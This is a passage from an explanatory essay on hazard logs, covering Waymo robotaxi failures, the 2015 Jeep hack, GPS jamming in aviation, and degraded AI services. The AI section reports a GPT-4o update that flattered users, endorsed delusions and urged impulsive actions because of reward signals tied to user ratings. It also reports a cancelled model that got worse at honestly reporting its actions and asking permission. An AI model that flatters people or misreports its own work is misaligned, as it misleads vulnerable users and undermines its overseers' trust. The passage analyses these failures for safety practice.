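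Human drivers did badly in Atlanta too, and several ordinary cars were completely under water. But Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how one of its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which would come without a weather warning.

Waymo paused its service in six southern cities later that month. It resumed passenger rides in San Antonio only in September, after introducing faster heavy-rain alerts and updates that help the cars detect floodwater and choose routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

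Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The incident is poor evidence that the correction works, but it doesn't prove that the correction failed, because stopping in front of deep water is much safer than driving into it, even if the car blocks the street. As with the school buses, judging the correction requires knowing how many times the cars met water they could not cross, and in how many of those cases they stopped in time.

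### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that its engineers expected roadworks and police activity to look different on freeways than on city streets. So they had foreseen the hazard, but assumed the cars would recognise a closed road and stay out of it.

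In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better information about planned closures would have helped in Phoenix, but it would not fix the way the cars prioritise hazards.

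Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car if it may be inside one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said that cars repeatedly entering active construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on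 freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone events had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in other states as well. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Freeway service had run for about five months before the first event in the recall report, and a little over four months passed between the correction and the event on US 101. A quiet period of that length would not have been surprising even if the software correction had done nothing, so it proved little. The better measure is again the number of encounters, in this case how many active construction zones the cars passed and how many they entered.

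The 16 cars in these construction-zone events also arrived in groups of one, five, seven and three. They ran the same software, so if one car entered a closed zone, the next was likely to do the same. This is another common-cause failure, but here the operator has a chance to intervene. Once one car has entered a closed zone, the company could remove that stretch of road from the whole fleet's map before finding out why the car went in.

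### Restricting the cars or changing the software

Waymo responded to all three problems by first narrowing the cars' operational design domain or suspending service, then changing how the cars behave.

| Problem | Restriction | Software or system change | Later trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark signals | Service suspended on 20 December, about an hour after the surge | Blackout marking and alerts, by 30 January | Stalls on 4 July, during holiday celebrations |
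| Flooded roads | Weather and map limits from 20 April | Better flood detection, by September | Atlanta on 20 May; San Francisco on 18 November |
| Freeway construction | No driverless freeway service from 19 May | New software, 16 to 29 June | US 101 on 5 November |

A restriction is much faster than a correction, mainly because nobody has to understand the fault first. Waymo closed freeways to its cars a day after the Bay Area events, but it needed another four weeks before it could start installing a correction. A restriction is also easier to verify, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot drive into a freeway construction zone, whatever is wrong with its software.

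How reliably a restriction keeps cars away from a hazard depends on how well the operator can locate the hazard. Cars can reliably avoid freeways because their locations are fixed. Flooding moves, so the operator has to predict it from forecasts and alerts, as in Atlanta. When a hazard can appear without warning, the car itself has to recognise it, which requires better software or sensors.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Without freeways, some trips take longer or cost more, and passengers may choose a human driver, who may be less safe. The fleet also stops gathering evidence about the conditions in which it had trouble. Waymo has partly avoided this loss of evidence outside California by continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. This approach is sensible as long as the company counts every time a specialist had to prevent the car from entering a construction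 zone.

The operator should therefore restrict driving first and treat the software change as unproven when it lifts the restriction. After the June update, Waymo could have returned to freeways but kept its cars away from stretches with planned work until specialists had driven past several hundred active zones without an error. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without an error would show with 95% confidence that the cars entered fewer than one zone in 100. That is weak evidence for a fleet of thousands, but it measures the hazard directly, unlike a few months without a known event.

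### Are such events too rare to anticipate?

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" in its filing, and it has a reasonable case. Power cuts that darken a third of a large city are rare, and no robotaxi fleet of Waymo's size had been through one. Time engineers spend on a once-in-a-decade event is time not spent on the crashes that injure people every day. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. The stalled cars were also working as designed, since they were meant to stop when a situation was unclear.

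Koopman replied that if a company mishandles a blackout, regulators would be "derelict" not to demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake. He called the blackout a warning. The city made a similar point in its comments to the utilities commission. Whatever companies call such events, everyone knows that power failures and earthquakes will happen in San Francisco. Nobody can predict when, but a hazard log needs only the possibility and a rough frequency.

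They also become more frequent as a company expands. Waymo was operating in 12 cities by May 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). If each city has a major power cut once every ten years, Waymo should expect more than one a year. Other companies have common-cause failures too. For example, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic at once in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

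An earthquake would be harder for Waymo's cars to handle than the blackout. It could start fires, cut the mobile network and bring down bridges that the cars' maps still show as open. Waymo's correction for blackouts relies on sending information to the cars, so a car without a connection might not receive notice that it is in a blackout. Smith raised this possibility soon after the December event.

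Earthquakes are too rare for a company to prove by driving that its fleet will cope with one, but it can test its assumptions separately. It could send its remote assistants simulated requests from the whole fleet at once and measure how long they take to respond. It could also cut the connection to a group of cars on a closed track and see whether they clear the road. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that companies test in joint exercises with the city and update when their fleets or service areas grow.

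Koopman and Cummings both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. The queue example supports them, because a test with 100 cars would have found nothing wrong. A regulator could require a new load test each time the fleet doubles, at a small fraction of the cost of driving millions of kilometres. The test would not cover a disaster that nobody imagined, but it would have revealed the 20 December backlog problem before an ambulance had to wait behind a stalled car.

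## Security breaches: a hacked car and jammed satellite navigation

The San Francisco power cut stopped many robotaxis at once, on an arbitrary evening. An attacker can choose the timing, such as election night, and can try again if the attempt fails. A method that works on one car will usually work on every car with the same software.

Ordinary failure statistics are little help with security breaches, because they assume independent events at a constant rate. Suppose 1.4 million cars each spend a year on the road and nobody takes control of any of them remotely. By the rule of three, the rate is at most about two per million cars a year, with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is correct, but the data come from a year in which nobody had both the skill and the wish to attack. Once somebody finds a way in, the number of cars attacked the following week depends mostly on that person's intentions.

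The severity recorded in the hazard log may also be wrong if someone can trigger the hazard deliberately. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, known as the TIGARS notes, analysed a golf cart converted into a self-driving taxi for private land. One hazard was an unnecessary emergency stop. An accidental stop would be harmless in most places, but someone who can trigger it on purpose will choose a dangerous one, such as the middle of a junction.

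### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

In July 2015 the magazine *Wired* described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken over a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St Louis from Miller's house. They reached the car through its mobile-phone connection. The driver, a journalist, had agreed to the experiment without knowing what they would do. The researchers turned on the wipers and the radio, then disabled the accelerator. The Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic, but nobody was hurt.

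Three days after the article appeared, the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It said it knew of no injuries from such an attack, and that this one had required rare expertise, long physical access to a vehicle and a great deal of time.

Miller and Valasek needed physical access to one Jeep to find the weakness, but they could then use it on Jeeps they had never touched. As Bloomfield and colleagues note, an attacker can buy any car on general sale and practise on it.

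No one was harmed before or after the article, so a hazard log that tracked only harm would have shown no change. But the article changed what people knew about who could interfere with the car, from how far away, and how many other cars had the same weakness.

Carmakers had earlier reasons to doubt that the risk of remote interference was negligible. In 2011 a team from two American universities described taking over a car remotely, without naming the model, and no recall followed. In 2013 Miller and Valasek controlled a Ford and a Toyota from a laptop connected inside the car. Toyota replied that its concern was wireless attacks from outside. A reviewer who treated a demonstration on another manufacturer's car as a reason to reopen a hazard-log entry could have reopened it in 2011, four years before the recall.

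The day before the recall, the researchers' route through the mobile network was blocked, which protected the whole fleet at once. Fiat Chrysler also sent owners new software on a USB stick, which updated cars one at a time.

In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that the Jeep attack was no longer an isolated incident. They also noted growing interest in attacking manufacturers' servers, to which more and more cars connect. An attacker can reach many cars through one server.

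### How often aircraft lose the signal

Attacks on cars are still too rare to show a useful trend, but interference with satellite navigation systems such as GPS is common enough to track. The signals travel more than 20,000 km and are very weak when they arrive. Jamming drowns them in noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position, sometimes without warning the crew.

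Most deliberate interference that seriously affects airliners comes from armed forces. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control trade body CANSO, dates the sharp rise in interference to August 2023 and notes that civil aircraft are not the intended targets. They are affected because they fly over or near conflict zones.

The most useful record belongs to the airlines' association IATA, which collects flight data from more than 300 operators. The record begins in August 2021. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the following rates, the last of which is provisional.

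| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 28.1 | 30.9 | 39.9 | 56.1 | 57.1 |

Aircraft record these losses automatically, so the rise cannot come from pilots becoming keener to report.

AIN (2025) reports that signal losses recorded by the same programme rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, to 3.2 times the earlier number. The rate per flight only doubled, and the remaining factor of 1.6 presumably comes from a larger number of recorded flights. The rate per flight is the right figure for an airline that wants to know how dangerous a flight has become.

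The airlines' own incident reports suggest that the problem kept growing in 2025, although the table suggests it levelled off. IATA (2026) found that reported jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing by 193%. Over the same two years the recorded rate of signal loss rose by 43%. Some of the difference may come from more flights and from crews learning to recognise spoofing. But the automatic record did not yet measure spoofing, so it could stay flat while this more dangerous kind of interference grew. An entry worded "loss of satellite signal" also leaves out spoofing.

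Daily counts differ even more. CANSO cites a rise from 300 incidents a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 in August. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes a Zurich researcher's figure of about 900 affected flights a day. IATA's rate, applied to the 38.7 million flights of 2025, would give about 6,000 losses a day. It is safer for an operator to use one source throughout, because these sources count different things and switching between them could show a large change that didn't happen.

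Voluntary reports are even weaker evidence. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) quotes *Aviation Week* as reporting about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and a belief that the true number is 50 times higher. India counted 1,951 cases of interference in two years, but according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*, it began collecting them only when reporting became mandatory in November 2023, so the count cannot show whether interference had increased.

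Guidance from EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lets airlines stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because the reports had become a burden and added little. Reports of jamming in Europe may therefore soon fall even if jamming does not. EASA still wants a report of every case of spoofing. It tracks jamming through the position messages that aircraft broadcast, calculating the share of the day's aircraft in a region that had poor position quality. This is sensible, because the broadcasts provide a rate along with the number of aircraft it is based on, and crews can spend their reporting time on the events that investigators understand least.

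### Neither rare nor local

Worldwide averages understate the risk in the worst-affected regions. Swedish authorities found interference on 27.4% of flights in the Baltic region in April 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. Long-haul operators quoted by RNT Foundation say they encounter it on almost every flight from Europe towards Asia and the Middle East. EASA's list of the main affected regions on 25 November 2026 had 49 entries for the previous month. Many were near wars, but the list also included Bangkok, Delhi and Addis Ababa.

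Suppose a drone company assumed that its aircraft would lose satellite navigation on one flight in a thousand, each at a different time and place. The Baltic figure is 274 times higher. That figure doesn't apply directly to drones, because an airliner at cruising height is exposed to transmitters that hills and buildings would block for a low-flying drone. The bigger problem is the assumption that the failures are separate, because one transmitter can affect every drone in range. If the drones' emergency procedure is to fly home by satellite navigation, that procedure will fail too. The company needs a way to land drones without satellite navigation, and enough room for many to land at once.

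The effects also outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 450 km in 30 minutes, so it may begin its approach to an airport free of interference without a working receiver.

Ships spend longer in jammed areas than aircraft do because they are slower. An airliner crosses a jammed area 200 km wide in 13 minutes, while a ship at 15 knots needs about seven hours. A ship typically uses satellite positions both to navigate and to tell other ships where it is, so jamming can weaken two protections against collision. A human crew can fall back on radar and landmarks, but a ship without a crew can do so only if its designers planned for it.

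Aircraft safeguards have the same weakness. IATA lists terrain warnings, collision avoidance and position broadcasts among the systems that interference can disable or mislead. Pilots hear false orders to pull up while flying at a safe height, and some switch the alarm off. Ron Hay, who heads an international pilots' federation, told Hunt that the warnings were becoming normal and that pilots might stop trusting them. A safety case is therefore wrong to count the terrain alarm as independent protection against navigation errors, because spoofing can both cause the error and lead the crew to ignore the alarm.

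It is uncertain how much this adds to the number of accidents. On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance hit a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, before dawn, and four people died. Military jamming had disrupted its GPS, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026). But the military had announced the jamming in advance, stopped it when the air traffic controller asked, and got permission to resume only after the pilots said they could see the airport. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, argued that losing GPS should never be enough to cause a crash. The NTSB does not expect to name a cause until 2027. The crash does not prove that jamming killed anyone, but it is reason enough to check the assumption that crews can always manage without GPS, especially at night among mountains.

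### What regulators and operators changed

European regulators have rewritten the assumption itself. Their initial response aimed only to contain incidents, according to AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference*. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) instead assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. (EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic across Europe.)

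One of the actions corrects a rule that depended on the old assumption. From 2030, European regulation will restrict conventional approaches that use ground transmitters, in favour of procedures that rely heavily on satellites. EASA now plans to amend the rule so that crews can keep using the ground equipment, which is part of the backup they now need for satellite navigation.

Other actions in the plan will take longer. Guidance on national contingency plans is due in 2027, and flight simulators that reproduce interference and better recovery of aircraft receivers are due in 2028. The increase that EASA describes began in February 2022, so some crews will have faced spoofing in flight for years before they can practise for it in a simulator. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) has issued new training requirements and standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference.

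According to the plan, no real-time monitoring tools are available, which delays awareness of new interference. It proposes using the logs that aircraft store after each flight to prepare for new forms of attack. The feasibility study for this post-event analysis did not yet have a confirmed owner.

IATA recommends that airlines use safety performance indicators based on cockpit alerts and periodically check their exposure to interference. The check should be based on the airline's own routes, because adding a flight to Tbilisi changes its exposure even if interference there stays the same.

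The United States is further behind. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes jamming at Denver in 2022 and spoofing near Dallas that year that delayed more than 230 departures. Four years later, the FAA had not completed its risk assessments for such threats, according to the GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). The FAA can also investigate only after somebody reports an event, partly because it lacks the money for continuous monitoring. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the GAO's recommendations. Until the FAA completes the assessments, it has no recorded assumptions to check against a rising count of incidents.

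### What to record in place of a rate

Security-informed safety analysis covers deliberate causes of a hazard as well as accidental ones. In the golf cart's hazard log, a missing camera image could come from a hardware failure or from someone tampering with the lens. Both lead to the same needless stop. Engineers can estimate how often cameras fail, but they can't use tests to find out how often someone will cover one.

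The TIGARS team drew on PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018 on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. Its recommendations range from company culture and secure design to maintaining defences and handling incidents. PAS 11281 warns that security can change which systems matter for safety, who has a stake in them and whether the original safety assumptions hold. For example, an analysis of a shuttle's brakes would need to include the ticketing server, which it ordinarily leaves out, if an attacker could reach the brakes through it.

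For the driverless shuttle, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Shuttle acts on a false satellite position |
| Who could cause it | Armed forces at a distance; a person with a transmitter near the route |
| Access needed | Radio range only; no contact with the vehicle |
| What shares the weakness | Every shuttle in the fleet, and the map on the remote operator's screen |
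| What still works | Cameras and laser scanners matched against a stored map; wheel sensors |
| Review the entry when | Interference appears in the region; someone demonstrates an attack on a similar receiver; the receiver or its software changes; a position disagrees with the wheel sensors |

The log's field for shared weaknesses is often the most important. Here the remote operator, whom the log counts as a safeguard, would also see the wrong position for the shuttle.

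Several of the triggers for review lie outside the operator's own records. Bloomfield and colleagues advise reviewing the analysis periodically, after an update to a safety-related component, and whenever new information about threats or vulnerabilities becomes available. They also warn that defences weaken as attackers improve. An unchanged lock that was adequate when the shuttle entered service may be inadequate five years later.

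UN Regulation 155 makes part of this compulsory for carmakers in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks and new weaknesses once they are on the road, and check whether its defences still work. It must be able to supply data on attempted attacks as well as successful ones, a broader duty than most crash-reporting rules impose. It must also report the results to the approval authority at least once a year.

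A yearly report is useful for oversight, but it is far too slow for finding a new attack, and so is a safety committee that meets every six months. A new weakness can become public on any day, so somebody has to follow news of attackers and their methods continuously. A small shuttle company could pay a specialist service to watch for weaknesses in its components and give one person the authority to restrict the fleet the same day.

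### Whether to score the likelihood of an attack

No operator can deal with every possible attack at once, so engineers need to rank them. The TIGARS risk assessment ranks scenarios by the capability an attacker would need and by the consequences. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle security, similarly rates how feasible an attack is, based on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it takes. An attack that requires a week inside the car is surely less urgent than one that works by telephone. Other engineers can check these judgements.

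Converting an attack's difficulty score into a frequency causes problems. Before July 2015, the attack on the Jeep would have scored as very difficult because it took experts a long time. If somebody then shares a finished tool, a beginner may need only minutes, and the score moves to the other end of the scale although no car has changed. In a risk grid, "very difficult" easily becomes "improbable", and reviewers then check the entry less often, even though one publication could invalidate it. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. Spraying paint on a camera takes no skill, yet it may never happen on a given route.

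For the golf cart, Bloomfield and colleagues avoided the question by assuming a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the system. That assumption is prudent, but on a vehicle with hundreds of connections it would leave engineers with a long list and no order of priority.

A rate still makes sense for much of the jamming that airliners meet. The people responsible are not targeting the airline and do not change their methods when it adapts, so the share of Baltic flights affected last month is a fair forecast for next month, unless a war starts or ends. An operator could therefore log a measured rate for this kind of interference, with an expiry date a few weeks away. For attacks aimed at its own vehicles, it should score the effort required and keep that score out of the frequency column.

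## Two AI services that degraded: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Claude in August 2025

A chatbot that starts giving worse answers may register no error, because it still replies promptly and fluently, whereas an aircraft's receiver registers the loss of a satellite signal immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described such a case in detail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Anthropic took until mid-September 2025 to fix three faults that had made Claude less reliable since August.

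### The update that users preferred

GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI updates such a model. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It also endorsed delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

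Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version also seemed to like it, while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), although its published rules for the model discouraged it. Managers gave the A/B test more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

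The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because people like flattery, so the hazard itself could raise the score. Such a test also compares a new version with the current one, so it can easily miss a fault that both share. The testers' unease was an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that good ratings meant good behaviour.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions included with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

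### What OpenAI's account left out

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said users in the trial were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which was one reason it won. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

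The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding, and described its responses as "more balanced". However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. The rollback therefore undid the latest increase in sycophancy, but nobody had shown that the remaining level was safe.

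The use of ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking it for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This made flattery more dangerous, because praising someone's decision to stop taking medication can kill them, while praising their business plan may lose them money. In March 2025, Altman and other executives had received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

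After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The figure indicates how many vulnerable people a sycophantic update could reach, though it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

### A reconstructed entry for sycophancy

The following hazard-log entry is a reconstruction. Its facts come from OpenAI's account and the New York Times investigation, but its wording and layout are invented.

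| Field | Before April 2025 (reconstruction) | After the withdrawal (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Model flatters users | Model agrees with false beliefs or encourages harmful plans |
| Possible accident | User acts on bad advice | User in a crisis harms themselves or someone else |
| Assumed frequency | Low; nobody has measured it | Unknown until tests give a rate for each version, with personal conversations counted separately |
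| Assumptions | Users mostly want information; good ratings mean good answers | Many users want personal advice; good ratings may reward flattery |
| Controls | Written rules for the model; main reward signal; expert testers; A/B test | Sycophancy tests; testers' doubts can block a launch; rollback |
| Status | Tolerable | Open, because the restored version has the same hazard |

OpenAI promised several of the new controls in its post-mortem. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flawed personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. Its tests for deception and invented facts had until then been used mostly to track progress. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

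A rule that lets a tester's impression block a launch is valuable only if managers use it even when the commercial figures favour launching. The pressure that had favoured the April update continued after it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff of severe competitive pressure and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

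### A routing fault that became twenty times as common

Claude degraded in August 2025 because of faults in the computers and software that run it; the model's training had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the figures.

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a much longer window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words). From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers.

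On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its servers. The change unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing fault was the same as three weeks earlier, but the load-balancing change had made the hazard 20 times as frequent. A rise of that size would move a hazard up at least one frequency band in a typical risk grid.

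The share of requests also understates how many people had trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some users could have repeated problems while others noticed none.

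Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform by 16 September. Two other faults overlapped with this one. One was a wrong setting on some servers, introduced on 25 August, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers reversed it on 2 September.

The remaining fault had been present for months without visible trouble. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one of the likelier ones. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the calculation, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper error, previously hidden by the workaround, in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the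 chips. A hazard-log entry for the workaround would have needed a warning against removing it without testing for the original symptom on every model and type of chip.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

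The fault was hard to detect in its early stage, as an invented example shows. Suppose a correctly configured server completes 80% of test tasks and a wrongly configured one completes 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrongly configured server, the average success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and engineers would need about 250,000 test tasks for that drop to reach twice the typical chance variation. If 16% go there, the average falls by 3.2 points and about 625 tasks are enough. A moderately large test could therefore have caught the fault at the end of August, but only if it ran on the servers customers were using. Anthropic's remedy was to run quality tests continuously on those servers.

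Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. Users who submitted bad answers alerted engineers to a problem and gave them examples to study. Later user reports also led Anthropic to reverse the compiler-related change on an older model, Claude Opus 3, eight days after doing so on Claude Haiku 3.5. Automated monitoring was not enough without people's reports, as in the study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

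When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change made that day. Anthropic acknowledged it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. A chart of complaints per thousand users, with every server change marked on it, would have shown the jump and the load-balancing change on the same date.

This entry is also a reconstruction. The figures and most of the new controls come from Anthropic, and the earlier column is a guess at what a reasonable log would have contained.

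| Field | Before August 2025 (reconstruction) | After September 2025 (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Request goes to a server configured for other work | The same |
| Possible accident | User relies on a poor answer, such as faulty code | The same, with repeated errors for one user because routing is sticky |
| Assumed frequency | Negligible | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour; now measured continuously |
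| Assumptions | Load balancing affects speed, not quality | Any load-balancing change can alter the frequency |
| Controls | Benchmarks; spot checks; release to a small group first | Corrected routing; more sensitive tests, also on live servers; tools for examining user reports |
| Review when | A new model or server type arrives | Load balancing changes, or complaints rise |

### Claude Code in spring 2026

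Half a year later, users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced their complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons less by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Software repeatedly deletes Claude's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
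| New instruction limits the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. The company again struggled to distinguish the early complaints from normal feedback, and it said users' reports allowed it to find and fix the causes. This result is disappointing given the promises of September 2025.

The promises, however, concerned the servers that run the model, and these faults were in Claude Code, the software around the model. Anthropic could confirm at once that the servers were working properly. Better server tests may well have helped it rule out the servers quickly, but those tests could not find a fault in Claude Code.

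Anthropic made the reasoning change as a deliberate trade-off after tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits, and it told users about the change in the program. Earlier reasoning was meant to be deleted once, after an hour's pause, but a bug repeated the deletion at every step. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment ran only inside Anthropic, so its staff worked under different conditions from its customers.

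Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a decline. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The company has since promised to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact version customers get.

The explanation came too late for many users. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not a detailed account seven weeks after it began. This is reasonable even when the cause is unknown, because customers who know that Anthropic is investigating can check Claude's work more carefully.

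### OpenAI's later releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious change. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a safety researcher asked colleagues to check how often it mentioned goblins. Mentions had risen 175% since launch. OpenAI did not find this alarming and investigated the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

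Engineers then split the count by condition, as the shuttle's reviewers did with rain. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to encourage playful language had favoured goblin metaphors, and they had spread to conversations without that personality. By the time engineers understood this, the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and it used them too.

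The goblin references were harmless, but as with the GPT-4o update, a reward signal had encouraged more than its designers intended. If OpenAI had investigated fully in November, it might have corrected the training data before GPT-5.5. The delay is a good reason to investigate harmless oddities, at least when they have become more than twice as common.

There is better evidence that OpenAI kept its promises about releases. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the launch in September 2026 over the model's behaviour, which had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission.

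On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, briefer and less flattering. The same day it disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of its measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI had promised to publish such limitations, although it showed the error rates only in a chart, without exact figures. Users still find some problems first. After GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July 2026, OpenAI used their feedback to identify faults, including worse performance in some tasks shared between several agents, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*.

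### What companies choose to publish

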